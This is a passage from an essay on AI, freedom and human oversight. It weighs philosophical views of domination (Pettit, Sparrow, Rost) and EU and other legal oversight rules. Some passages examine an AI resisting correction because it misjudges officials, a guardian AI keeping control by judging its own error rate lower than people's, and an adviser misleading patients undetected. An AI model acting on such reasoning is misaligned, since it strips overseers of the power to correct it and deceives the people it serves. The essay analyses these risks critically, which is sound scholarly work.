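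He proposes aiming for *symbiosis* instead. AI systems would help meet people's needs and respect their rights, but they wouldn't be part of anyone's bid for power and would resist any person or group that tried to take them over. He compares them to universities, whose own norms help them withstand political pressure, and to a constitutional court. The systems might develop some goals of their own, which people would freely help fulfil in return for the benefits.

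The difficulty is that the AI has to tell a takeover from a correction. A government might order changes to an AI because it has found a dangerous fault, or because it wants help rigging an election. In both cases, officials tell the AI to accept new instructions, and whether they succeed depends on the AI's own judgment. If the AI mistakes honest officials for usurpers, it will resist their correction, which is the kind of resistance that Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out.

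Friederich could reply that courts also judge whether a government's orders are lawful, and that this makes democracies safer. But judges retire, voters can amend a constitution, and a court depends on other people to enforce its rulings. A highly capable AI might have none of these limits. Friederich accepts that aiming for symbiosis quickly would be very dangerous if AI with harmful goals turned out to be the greater threat, and he later thought that the development of such AI may have to slow radically.

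Another argument is that a benevolent AI would have to keep control permanently, even if it mainly wanted people to be free. Laws and institutions restrain people who would harm others, and most people are freer as a result. A sufficiently capable AI could expect to do this better than any human institution, while leaving each person more freedom than governments do now. If it then handed control back, people would lose some of that freedom along with their safety.

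One reply is that people must choose between deciding for themselves and trusting an AI that other people have built, because a flawless guardian isn't an available option. The harder it is to give an AI the right goals, the stronger the case for leaving decisions with institutions whose faults are familiar. This is a good reason not to build a guardian, but it helps less once a confident one exists. As in the off-switch game, the AI would compare its own chance of error with ours and conclude that it shouldn't wait for our decision.

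Another reply is that the AI could act like a parent who keeps a child safe for a time and then steps back. People might become wiser with its protection and help, and it could withdraw as they did. We know from long experience that children grow up, but we have no comparable record of humanity becoming fit to do without a guardian. If the AI set the standard for readiness, it could always judge that people fell slightly short. A date fixed in advance would avoid that, as long as the AI withdrew on that date even if it thought people weren't ready. Critics who understand freedom as non-domination would add that people are not free until the AI withdraws.

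Refusing to help takes much less power than ruling does, so an AI could have some independence without becoming a guardian. It could decline to rig an election or to treat a patient against her will, and still let its overseers correct it or shut it down. Anthropic asks roughly this of Claude in its constitution. Such an AI would refuse to help a would-be dictator, but he could then shut it down and replace it with one that obeyed him.

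## Whether people are free under an AI that could overrule them

Suppose a freedom-protecting AI could put the patient with the irregular heartbeat on a blood thinner against her will. She refuses the drug, and the AI accepts her refusal for the rest of her life. Although nobody has ever stopped her from doing what she chose, philosophers disagree about whether she has been free.

### The kind master

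The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described *negative* liberty as being able to "act unobstructed by others". By that standard, the patient is as free as anyone. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the usual counterexample, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could at any moment. If freedom is the absence of interference, the slave is free as long as his master leaves him alone, which most people find hard to accept. The slave also has reason to keep his master happy, so the master's power can shape what he does even if the master never uses it.

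Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, conclude that freedom means having no master at all. Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of this view, wrote in 1997 that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing, replacing, or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so, as *interference*, so deception and manipulation count as well as force. He uses *arbitrary* to mean unchecked, not unfair or unwise, so an AI could have arbitrary power even if all its interventions were excellent. The choices that matter most are the *basic liberties*, such as managing one's own affairs, which people need to live well in their society. People need enough protection in these choices to look each other in the eye without good reason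 for fear or deference, a standard Pettit calls the eyeball test.

The two views can rank the same threats in opposite orders. In this made-up example, *w* is the chance that someone will want to interfere with the patient this year, and *s* is the chance that someone who wants to interfere would succeed.

| Who might interfere | *w* | *s* | Chance of interference (*w·s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
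| Pushy insurer | 5% | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |

Someone who cares only about interference should worry a thousand times more about the insurer than about the AI. A republican also considers *s*. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, which Pettit wrote with Frank Lovett, argues that wherever someone has the power to interfere, protections should make interference as unlikely as possible. The patient is well protected against the insurer but hardly at all against the AI. Making the AI more benevolent lowers *w* but doesn't change *s*, and a wider capability gap would probably raise *s*.

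Pettit defends this view against the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is *subordination*, or ranking below another person. They disagree about cases like Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says Torvald's complete goodwill would end her subordination, but ending his domination requires a law that removes his power. Kolodny also holds that people can be inferior only to other people. If he is right, an AI with power over everyone wouldn't make anyone inferior, though the people who controlled it might.

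### Sparrow's argument

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever took control, people might never get it back and could at best hope to become the computers' pets. Many researchers responded by asking how to make such an AI friendly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people would be unfree even under a friendly AI.

Even if an AI interfered only for people's good, they would be like the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who can act as they wish only while he allows it. Some power must be compatible with freedom, or nobody in a well-run democracy would be free. Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify its decisions in terms its citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it.

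People who worry about superintelligence generally think that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. If they are right, nobody could stop a friendly AI when it failed to convince people, even if it listened and explained itself very well. People would be its pets, however kindly it treated them, and would have reason to pander to it as dogs do to their owners.

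One objection is that the AI could act as an executive, carrying out what people decide instead of deciding for them. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for reaching human goals, but an executive that obeys only because it wants to is still unchecked. If a general followed every order from parliament but commanded an army that nobody could resist, parliament would be governing with his permission.

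Another objection is that developers could build an AI that would never want to act against people. Sparrow argues that an AI that merely never *will* want this still dominates people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks an AI that never *could* want this would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that an AI with a permanently fixed idea of people's interests might get those interests wrong, and wonders whether something that can't form certain desires would be an agent at all.

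Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers that last doubt well by noting that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. But this doesn't show that developers could build such a limit or choose the right one.

Sparrow's argument seems sound if nobody can check the AI. He takes that premise from the researchers he criticises, and it may be false of many powerful systems. If people can still switch an AI off when it fails to convince them, his argument doesn't show that the AI is their master.

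### Whether an inability to interfere is a check

Sparrow's concession gives designers a goal, but it matters why the AI can't interfere. If it has no way to order drugs or instruct clinics, the patient is safe from forced treatment whatever the AI's goals are. If it has the means and only its design stops it from using them, she also depends on whoever can change the design. A company that could remove the limit with an update could interfere with her through the AI, so the company would be her master. Corrigibility raises the same problem, because her safety then depends on the people who can correct the AI.

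Torvald could promise never to use his power over Nora, but she would still depend on his will if he could release himself from the promise. She would have real protection if a court would hold him to it. Likewise, an AI's inability to interfere works as a check only if neither the AI nor a few people can undo it at will.

An AI that protects freedom needs some power, since it has to stop clinics from treating patients without consent. This need not violate anyone's basic liberties. Pettit counts a liberty as basic only if everyone can exercise it at the same time, so clinic staff can have no basic liberty to treat unwilling patients. In practice, though, the access that lets the AI cancel a treatment would often let it order one too.

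Kolodny and Thomas Simpson object that republican freedom is impossible. Anyone's neighbours could band together and overpower her, so by Pettit's standard everyone already has countless masters. Pettit replies that neighbours who might form such a group are different from an existing agent who can already interfere. He says a group starts to dominate when its members know that they would back each other, as in a café full of hostile racists where each knows that the others would support him if he told someone to leave.

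By this distinction, an existing superintelligence with power over people would dominate them, but one that somebody might build in 20 years doesn't dominate anyone yet. A hospital's advisory AI is a harder case if the company behind it can change a setting to give it the power to act. The AI may not have that power today, but the company already exists and may know that it could use the AI this way.

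### Several AIs that restrain one another

Suppose one AI wants to overrule the patient and a second AI can stop it. If the second AI steps in only when it chooses to, the patient depends on its goodwill instead. A reader commenting on the blog thezvi makes this criticism of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds look after humanity. The reader argues that because only other Minds can restrain a Mind, people remain pets, though perhaps beloved ones.

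The patient would be in a stronger position if she could start the process herself and the other AI had to respond. Pettit notes that laws protect people partly by letting them protect themselves, for example by going to court, filing for divorce or organising a strike. A patient who could call in a rival AI, and replace it if it failed her, would have similar protection.

This requires AIs that don't act together and a person who can tell which AI is right when they disagree. If each AI knows that the others would back it in overruling her, they are like the customers in the café and amount to one master. If no person can tell which AI is right, the AIs decide the dispute among themselves, and she has gained some safety but little freedom.

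### Whether a stronger mind is like physical law

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* points out that physical laws govern every movement of a person's body, yet she makes her own decisions. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict her choices or carry them out for her without taking away her influence over them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses the same comparison to describe a future in which people live well but AIs permanently control nearly all resources.

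The first essay admits an important difference, which is that a superintelligence could change a person so deeply that her later decisions were no longer hers. To identify her real decisions, the essay suggests imagining many ways her life could have gone, including some without a superintelligence, and asking what she would decide in each. The test would fail if an AI made her decisions in those imagined lives. But in practice the AI might be the one imagining them, and she would have to trust its report of what she had decided.

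These essays are about whether a decision is really the patient's own, while republicans ask whether she needs anyone's permission to carry it out. A slave who decides to visit the market has made his own decision, but his master can still forbid the trip. Pettit says that freedom requires independence from other people's wills, not from every circumstance. A storm may keep the patient at home, but it doesn't make her depend on anyone's favor or changes of mind.

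The comparison would work better for an AI that had no will. Hamilton describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could reduce domination in government, partly because they have no will and leave officials less discretion. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must be able to control the people behind the algorithm. Their argument seems plausible for a fixed formula that decides who gets a benefit. But an AI that protects freedom has to pursue a goal reliably as circumstances change, guided by its understanding of them, which is roughly how Pettit defines an agent.

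### Whether some domination is worth accepting

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would always be bad. He says Sparrow's reasoning implies that people should also hope God doesn't exist. He imagines humanity growing so decadent and fearful that it sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might build a superintelligence, and argues that an AI that could stop this would be better than one that couldn't. Parents also dominate their children, and couldn't care for them properly without any such power. Luck therefore thinks people should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much as they can have while a well-motivated AI can still interfere when that is right.

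His example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing worth wanting. But the people in it are about to harm others, so it gives the AI no reason to overrule a patient about her own heart. It also leaves the AI to judge when interference is right, and Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

### Rost's six conditions

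Rost considers an AI with more limits than Sparrow's. It is superintelligent and tries to do its job, but a constitution restricts it to one area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can suspend or end its role, and must regularly decide whether to renew it. He tests this arrangement against six conditions for legitimate authority.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
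|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for the AI's decisions | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control what it does | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if the AI fails | Fails; better institutions might help |
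| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Independent reviewers could enforce limits on the AI's role, and several AIs checking each other would avoid relying on a single system. But the limits would be under constant pressure. Legislators would see the AI doing well and give it more to do, each time through a proper vote. In a crisis, it might exceed its role and get approval afterwards. Many problems also cross any constitutional boundary on its role.

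The Romans sometimes managed to take such power back. In 458 BC they made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis, and he resigned after 16 days. Rost points out that Cincinnatus was only somewhat more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have faced consequences if he hadn't. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons to give up power.

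Legitimacy is harder to repair, because people might be unable to follow an AI's reasoning even if researchers eventually find ways to read it. The usual republican remedies for domination, replacing officials or narrowing their powers, offer little help when the power comes from the capability gap. Rost thinks philosophers would need a new account of what it means to justify a decision to people who can't understand the reasons, or for people to control something far more capable than themselves.

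In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for another. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governors and replace them. When an AI is radically more capable than people, they need to be able to evaluate it independently to understand its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions. If they lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together. Rost admits that this makes accountability look like more than a technical problem, so the shared cause is more informative than his count of four failures out of six.

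One objection is that Rost's conditions assume people can follow what their rulers do, so an AI that he defines as beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. He replies that the conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the test isn't biased against every institution, but the result for superintelligence still follows largely from his definition. His argument is most useful as an explanation of what existing checks depend on.

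### An AI that only advises

Rost's AI holds authority, so his conclusion doesn't directly apply to an AI that only advises. An adviser has no official role to expand, and people can manage without it if they have kept their skills. Legitimacy becomes a problem for the person who acts on the advice. A minister who follows a recommendation she can't understand still has formal authority, but the only reason she can give citizens for her decision is that the AI has usually been right.

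An adviser that can't force people to do anything could still dominate them, because Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference. If the system could mislead the patient whenever it liked, without anyone finding out, it would have the power to interfere with her choice even if it never lied. Picking true statements for their effect on her would probably count as interference too, because Pettit includes manipulating how someone understands an option.

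Unlike the slave, she can ignore the system, consult another, or ask her doctor. These alternatives check the system as long as they can expose misleading advice. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas argues that some seemingly innocent AI systems already dominate people because basic liberties increasingly depend on them. On Pettit's account, dependence alone doesn't seem to be enough for domination, since someone must also have unchecked power to interfere. With today's systems, the company that runs the adviser is more likely to have that power than the adviser itself.

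Rost's argument therefore applies to an advisory AI only to the extent that people can no longer evaluate its advice or do without it. Rost expects the problems of legitimacy and non-domination to become urgent as AI takes on more advisory roles, well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### A lasting arrangement without freedom

An arrangement under an AI that nobody can check could last indefinitely, but by Pettit's standard the people in it would not be free. If the AI took control during an epidemic, people would regain the power to decide only if the AI chose to return it. Even if the AI reliably did return it, a republican like Pettit couldn't accept this arrangement, though someone who cares only about actual interference could.

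An arrangement can also stop being free without any change in the AI. Suppose the patient's doctor is the last person who could catch the AI giving her misleading advice. When the doctor retires, the advice stays just as honest and the patient feels no different. Pettit thinks that people can be under another's power without knowing it, but that nobody can dominate others without knowing they have the power to interfere. A very capable AI would probably realise it had this power before the patient did.

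## Laws and institutions meant to keep people deciding

A hospital can lose its last doctor able to catch the AI's misleading advice without breaking any rule. A legislature could change that by requiring every hospital to keep someone who can overrule the system. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar requirement, but hospitals and lenders don't have to follow it yet.

### Europe's duty to oversee AI

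The duty covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that score borrowers, rank job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, report that the European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the European market to be high-risk.

Providers, the Act's term for companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop.

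The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisations that use the systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it could be dangerous even when they follow its instructions for use.

This partly solves the two lenders' dilemma because it binds both, so neither could gain an advantage by sacking everyone able to oversee its AI. However, they wouldn't have to review each loan, because the Act requires them to have people who can step in but doesn't specify how often those people should.

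Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament went further and warned that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The final Act omits this explanation and requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias.

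Making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Shaw and Nave told participants after every puzzle whether they had been right, and the faulty chatbot still misled them. The Act also places the duty to raise awareness on the provider, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that motivation and working conditions also contribute to the bias. A provider could put a warning on every screen but have no say over a hospital that gives each doctor 40 recommendations an hour.

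A violation would also be hard to prove. To show that a doctor deferred because of bias, an authority would need to know what an unbiased doctor would have decided, and often nobody knows that. A doctor who follows a system that is right 99% of the time may not be over-relying on it. Hospitals could therefore comply fully even if their doctors stopped overriding the system.

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The first date would apply to the lenders, and the second would probably apply to a diagnostic system sold as a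 medical device.

The European Commission wanted more time because Europe's standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline. Companies were waiting for the technical standards to learn what they had to do, and authorities needed them to know what to check. That is a reasonable ground for delay, but doctors' skills can fade in the meantime.

### Checking whether oversight works

National authorities will enforce these duties. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but will find it much harder to tell whether the person overseeing the system would know when to press the button. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) makes this point about Article 14, which requires that a person be *able* to override the system. The paper argues that a regulator can verify that ability no better than a client can.

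Companies tend to offer evidence that is easier to produce. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. Auditors could use a longer checklist, but *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) notes that such a list could be endless, with items ranging from the skills an overseer needs to the longest time she may spend on the task. An auditor with a checklist would notice if a hospital had trained nobody, but would miss a well-trained, well-rested doctor who approves everything.

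Inspectors could measure directly how well overseers catch mistakes by planting some in their work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest employers do. Even a short test can separate good overseers from poor ones. If inspectors hid 20 mistakes in a doctor's ordinary work and required him to catch at least 14, a doctor who catches 80% of mistakes would pass about 91% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 6% of the time.

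Testing doctors' oversight by planting errors becomes difficult once the AI makes only mistakes that no doctor would notice. Inspectors could plant obvious errors, but this would show only that doctors can catch mistakes the system no longer makes. If they planted subtle ones instead, no doctor would pass. The authority would then have to either withdraw a system that treats patients better than doctors do or stop requiring effective oversight, and it would be under great pressure to do the latter.

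Another option is to make companies pay when oversight fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that promises to pay that depend on the outcome can guarantee oversight only up to the penalty a court will enforce. As with the cost of human review, the penalty has to grow as errors become rarer. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to address the difficulty of proving such cases in court, but withdrew it in February 2025, and no successor is planned.

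### Green's objection

Some critics think that requiring people to oversee AI does harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, guidelines and court rulings from around the world. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe.

For example, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man because of a match that was plainly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it, although the chief said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the officers were less responsible than the people who chose such a system. The requirement for human oversight helped those people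 avoid blame.

Officials can also describe the same system in conflicting ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a second opinion that staff would review.

Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis* too, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a risk score inform a sentence but not determine it. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change any. Likewise, any advisory AI is useful to the patient only if its advice sometimes changes what she does, so a law can't protect her authority by forbidding the AI to influence her.

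He would have the public decide whether an agency may use an algorithm at all, instead of relying on a person to oversee each decision. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in a written report and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. He sorts the remaining decisions by how much they depend on judging individual circumstances, which he calls discretion.

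| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm helping only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm helping only where research shows a benefit |

This would make officials answer for the systems they choose. But it would hand many decisions to a trustworthy AI, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. People would still control which decisions the AI makes, but they would lose practice at making those decisions themselves. The public might later have to judge a renewed proposal without any staff who could tell whether the AI was still doing well.

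*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to Green's criticism by examining how the system's design, the overseer and her working conditions affect whether oversight works. Green's own evidence suggests that it sometimes can. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes safeguards based on how democracies treat officials. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials might abuse their power. Laux argues that overseers should likewise have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, decide in groups, hold narrow powers, work openly and answer to courts. These safeguards work well against lazy or corrupt overseers,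 but they help less when honest overseers all consult the same AI, because the whole group may then make the same mistake.

A third reply is that Green measures oversight by its results, while a right to refuse is valuable even to someone who uses it badly. That is a good defence of the patient's right to turn down a blood thinner, since it is her own life, but a weaker defence of a clerk's right to override the AI on somebody else's loan. The applicant gains no freedom when a less accurate person decides for her, unless she wanted a person to decide.

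### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. Data protection authorities and courts enforce these rights.

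Green points out that, if the rule is read literally, even token human involvement exempts a decision from it. A lender could pay someone to click "approve" and claim that its loans were no longer solely automated. Making people ask for a human afterwards also puts the burden on those who have already been harmed, and many won't know they can ask.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it replied only in general terms and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could have been left without an explanation from either company, since the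 agency would say that it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain the score.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered who had real authority and ignored who had formal authority. If courts applied this reasoning to medicine, a recommendation that doctors nearly always follow might count as the decision, even if a doctor signed it.

It is harder to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. Some official guidance treats agreeing with an algorithm too often as a sign that the algorithm is deciding alone. But a careful lender and a careless one would both agree with an accurate score most of the time. A rule that required some disagreement would also make decisions less accurate. Suppose a system is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions and its users have to reverse 5% of its answers to prove their independence. If they can't tell which answers are wrong, their accuracy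 falls to about 94%.

A better test is whether different advice would have changed the decision. Anthropic's trial used coin flips to measure this. A regulator could have a lender hide the score from its staff in one case out of fifty and compare those decisions with the rest. If staff refused far fewer applicants with poor scores when the scores were hidden, the score would be determining many of the decisions. The comparison wouldn't show whether the score or the staff were right.

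Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, warns that human involvement under the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act often risks being a formality. SCHUFA is the clearest sign that judges can examine whether that involvement is real. But Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects people against automation that others impose on them. The patient who asks the AI to make all her decisions has given her explicit consent, so the article offers her little protection from her own wish to delegate.

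### Decisions reserved for people

A more drastic rule reserves certain decisions for people, however good AI becomes at making them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses the fear that one country will automate its weapons because it thinks the other has. But it isn't a treaty, and no inspector or court enforces it.

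Even if both countries keep to it, a president might have only minutes to decide, using warnings and options that an AI has selected. Urgency is one of the conditions that shift real authority to whoever supplies the recommendation. To keep people in control of more than the final order, the two governments would also have to agree on how AI may be used to detect an attack and to choose the responses a president sees.

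California has debated a similar rule for work. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and lawmakers took up the idea again in 2026. A ban on dismissals decided by AI alone has the weakness that Green found in Article 22, because a manager can sign whatever the system proposes. The vetoed bill tried to prevent this by requiring a person to gather and review other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on the system. A manager who has read an employee's file and talked to her supervisor has some basis for disagreeing with the AI's recommendation.

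The AI Act contains a narrower version. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. If each independently caught half of the false matches, together they would miss only a quarter, but the second check adds nothing if both people trust the machine. Lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone losing their liberty.

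Unlike every other rule here, reserving decisions for people doesn't depend on their being better than the AI, or even nearly as good. As the capability gap grows, a society gives up more by reserving decisions, so it could probably keep only a short list. The best candidates are irreversible decisions and those that people value making for themselves. Reserving a decision also gives somebody a reason to stay in practice at making it, though a president who may never face a decision to use nuclear weapons can practise only in exercises.

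### Overseeing a delegate who knows more

Democracies already delegate to experts whom most voters couldn't correct. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target, currently 2%, and lets the Bank set interest rates. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can instruct the Bank on interest rates. The order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it, and after three months even with approval.

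This arrangement has lasted despite a wide gap in expertise between Parliament and the Bank. Members of Parliament don't need to understand the Bank's models, because a separate statistics office publishes the inflation rate and anyone can compare it with the target. Economists outside the Bank can tell them whether the governor's explanations for missing the target are sound. If Parliament dismissed everyone at the Bank, other people could do the job.

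An AI could have the same kind of narrow mandate where its results are as easy to see. A hospital, for instance, can count strokes and bleeds without knowing why the system recommended a drug. But an AI that advised a government on foreign policy would produce no such number, and if it were much more capable than anyone else, no outside experts could assess its excuses. Rost considers this loss of independent evaluation very damaging to his six conditions.

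A permanent mandate continues by default, but one that expires after three years ends unless somebody makes a case for renewing it. An expiry date is a good defence against habit because it makes people look at the arrangement again, though how well they can judge it depends on what they are able to see.

Suppose a health ministry checks 100 of a system's decisions before each renewal of its mandate, and the system's error rate has risen from 1% to 2%. About 40% of the time, the auditors would find no more than one error, and they might well renew the mandate without noticing the change. Checking 1,000 decisions would distinguish the two rates much better, but it would require ten times the work from auditors who can recognise an error.

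Courts offer a different model. A judge knows more law than most of the people before her, and they can appeal to other judges with similar training. An appeal from an AI to a less capable person would more often replace a good decision with a worse one. Appeals could still help with facts the AI didn't have, or with a patient's own values, where her word is the best evidence. Legislatures can also change the law that judges must apply in future cases, and legislators don't have to be better judges to do this.

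People might be able to control a highly capable AI by setting its rules and leaving individual cases to it. That works only while people write the rules. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and to help write, interpret and enforce the law. They might then shape the rules that govern them. He hopes that people and AI can reshape the legal order together in a way that preserves human agency, but warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised, more brittle and easier for AI agents to manipulate. A parliament could start by setting the terms of the AI's mandate itself, without asking the AI to draft them.

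Revoking a mandate requires people who can take over the work, as well as the legal power to revoke it. The Treasury can take over for three months because Britain has other people who know how to set interest rates. If an AI has replaced a hospital's doctors, the hospital must either renew the AI's mandate when it expires or stop treating patients. So a law that sets an expiry date should probably also fund staff who could take over, from the beginning, while there are still people to hire.

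### Protecting human influence across society

Rules for single systems don't address what happens when thousands of organisations replace people at once. Kulveit and colleagues suggest first measuring how far this has gone. Governments could track the share of national income that goes to AI as well as the share that goes to workers, how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They could also track how much AI contributes to writing new laws, and how complex those laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

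Such figures would give an early warning that no single hospital or lender could provide. They could also mislead, as formal authority does, because a survey would probably record a decision as a manager's if she signed it, even if the AI effectively made it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves consider it an open research question how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them.

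They would then limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing the income they generate to pay for human participation. In the example of the two lenders, dropping review is profitable because it attracts more applicants, so the state could charge a lender for every application that nobody reviews. The last column gives the charge above which each lender would keep its reviewers, whatever its rival did.

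| Situation | Profit per application with review | Profit without review, before the charge | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers at full skill | $6.00 | $5.00 | $1.40 |
| Reviewers prevent half as many errors | $4.50 | $5.00 | $2.30 |
| AI makes no errors for reviewers to catch | $6.00 | $8.00 | $4.40 |

In the first row, both lenders would be better off, because the charge only stops them from undercutting each other. In the last row, review only keeps people involved, and the state has to make review worth more than half of the $8 that each application brings in. Lenders would then have a strong reason to campaign against the charge, or to have someone glance at each application and call it a review.

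Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that a country that acts alone in limiting AI may fall behind others. They therefore describe such limits as mostly stopgaps, which might allow time for something better.

Their longer-term proposals would strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They would also require that people be able to understand the laws and research AI produces. One suggestion is to give each person an AI delegate, which would argue for her interests at a speed she couldn't match. The delegate might protect her interests very well, but if she can't follow the negotiations, she has still delegated her decisions and faces the same question of how she would know when to take them back.

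Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, prefer to use AI to help people deliberate with each other. A citizens' assembly, in which members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, usually has 50 to 200 people. Larger consultations attract thousands of comments that nobody has time to read. Enríquez and colleagues think AI could summarise and group these comments, translate between languages, keep discussions civil and prompt people to reflect before they post. The AI would not need to reach conclusions for anyone, and they would not give it a direct role in formal decisions.

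They would also let AI save time only on finding and understanding information. People would still weigh it themselves, which is slow but is partly how they change their minds and come to understand their opponents. Unlike most of the other remedies, the proposal gives citizens practice at a skill that reliance on AI tends to weaken. It is also vulnerable to competition, because a government that waits for its citizens to deliberate will act later than one that asks an AI.

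The AI that summarises a debate also has some power over it. If 10,000 people comment and 200 of them raise the same unusual objection, a summary of the ten most common views will probably leave it out. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that minority views are often under-represented in the data that models learn from and in the summaries they write. Organisers could publish all the comments, have several systems summarise them, and let any group whose view is missing add it. People also tend to like an AI that agrees with them, so a platform competing for users might drop the parts that make deliberation useful. Enríquez and colleagues argue for building such systems, but they don't show that many people would use them or that governments would listen to the results.

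### Agreements to slow down

All these rules would be easier to keep if AI companies and governments felt less need to race each other. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

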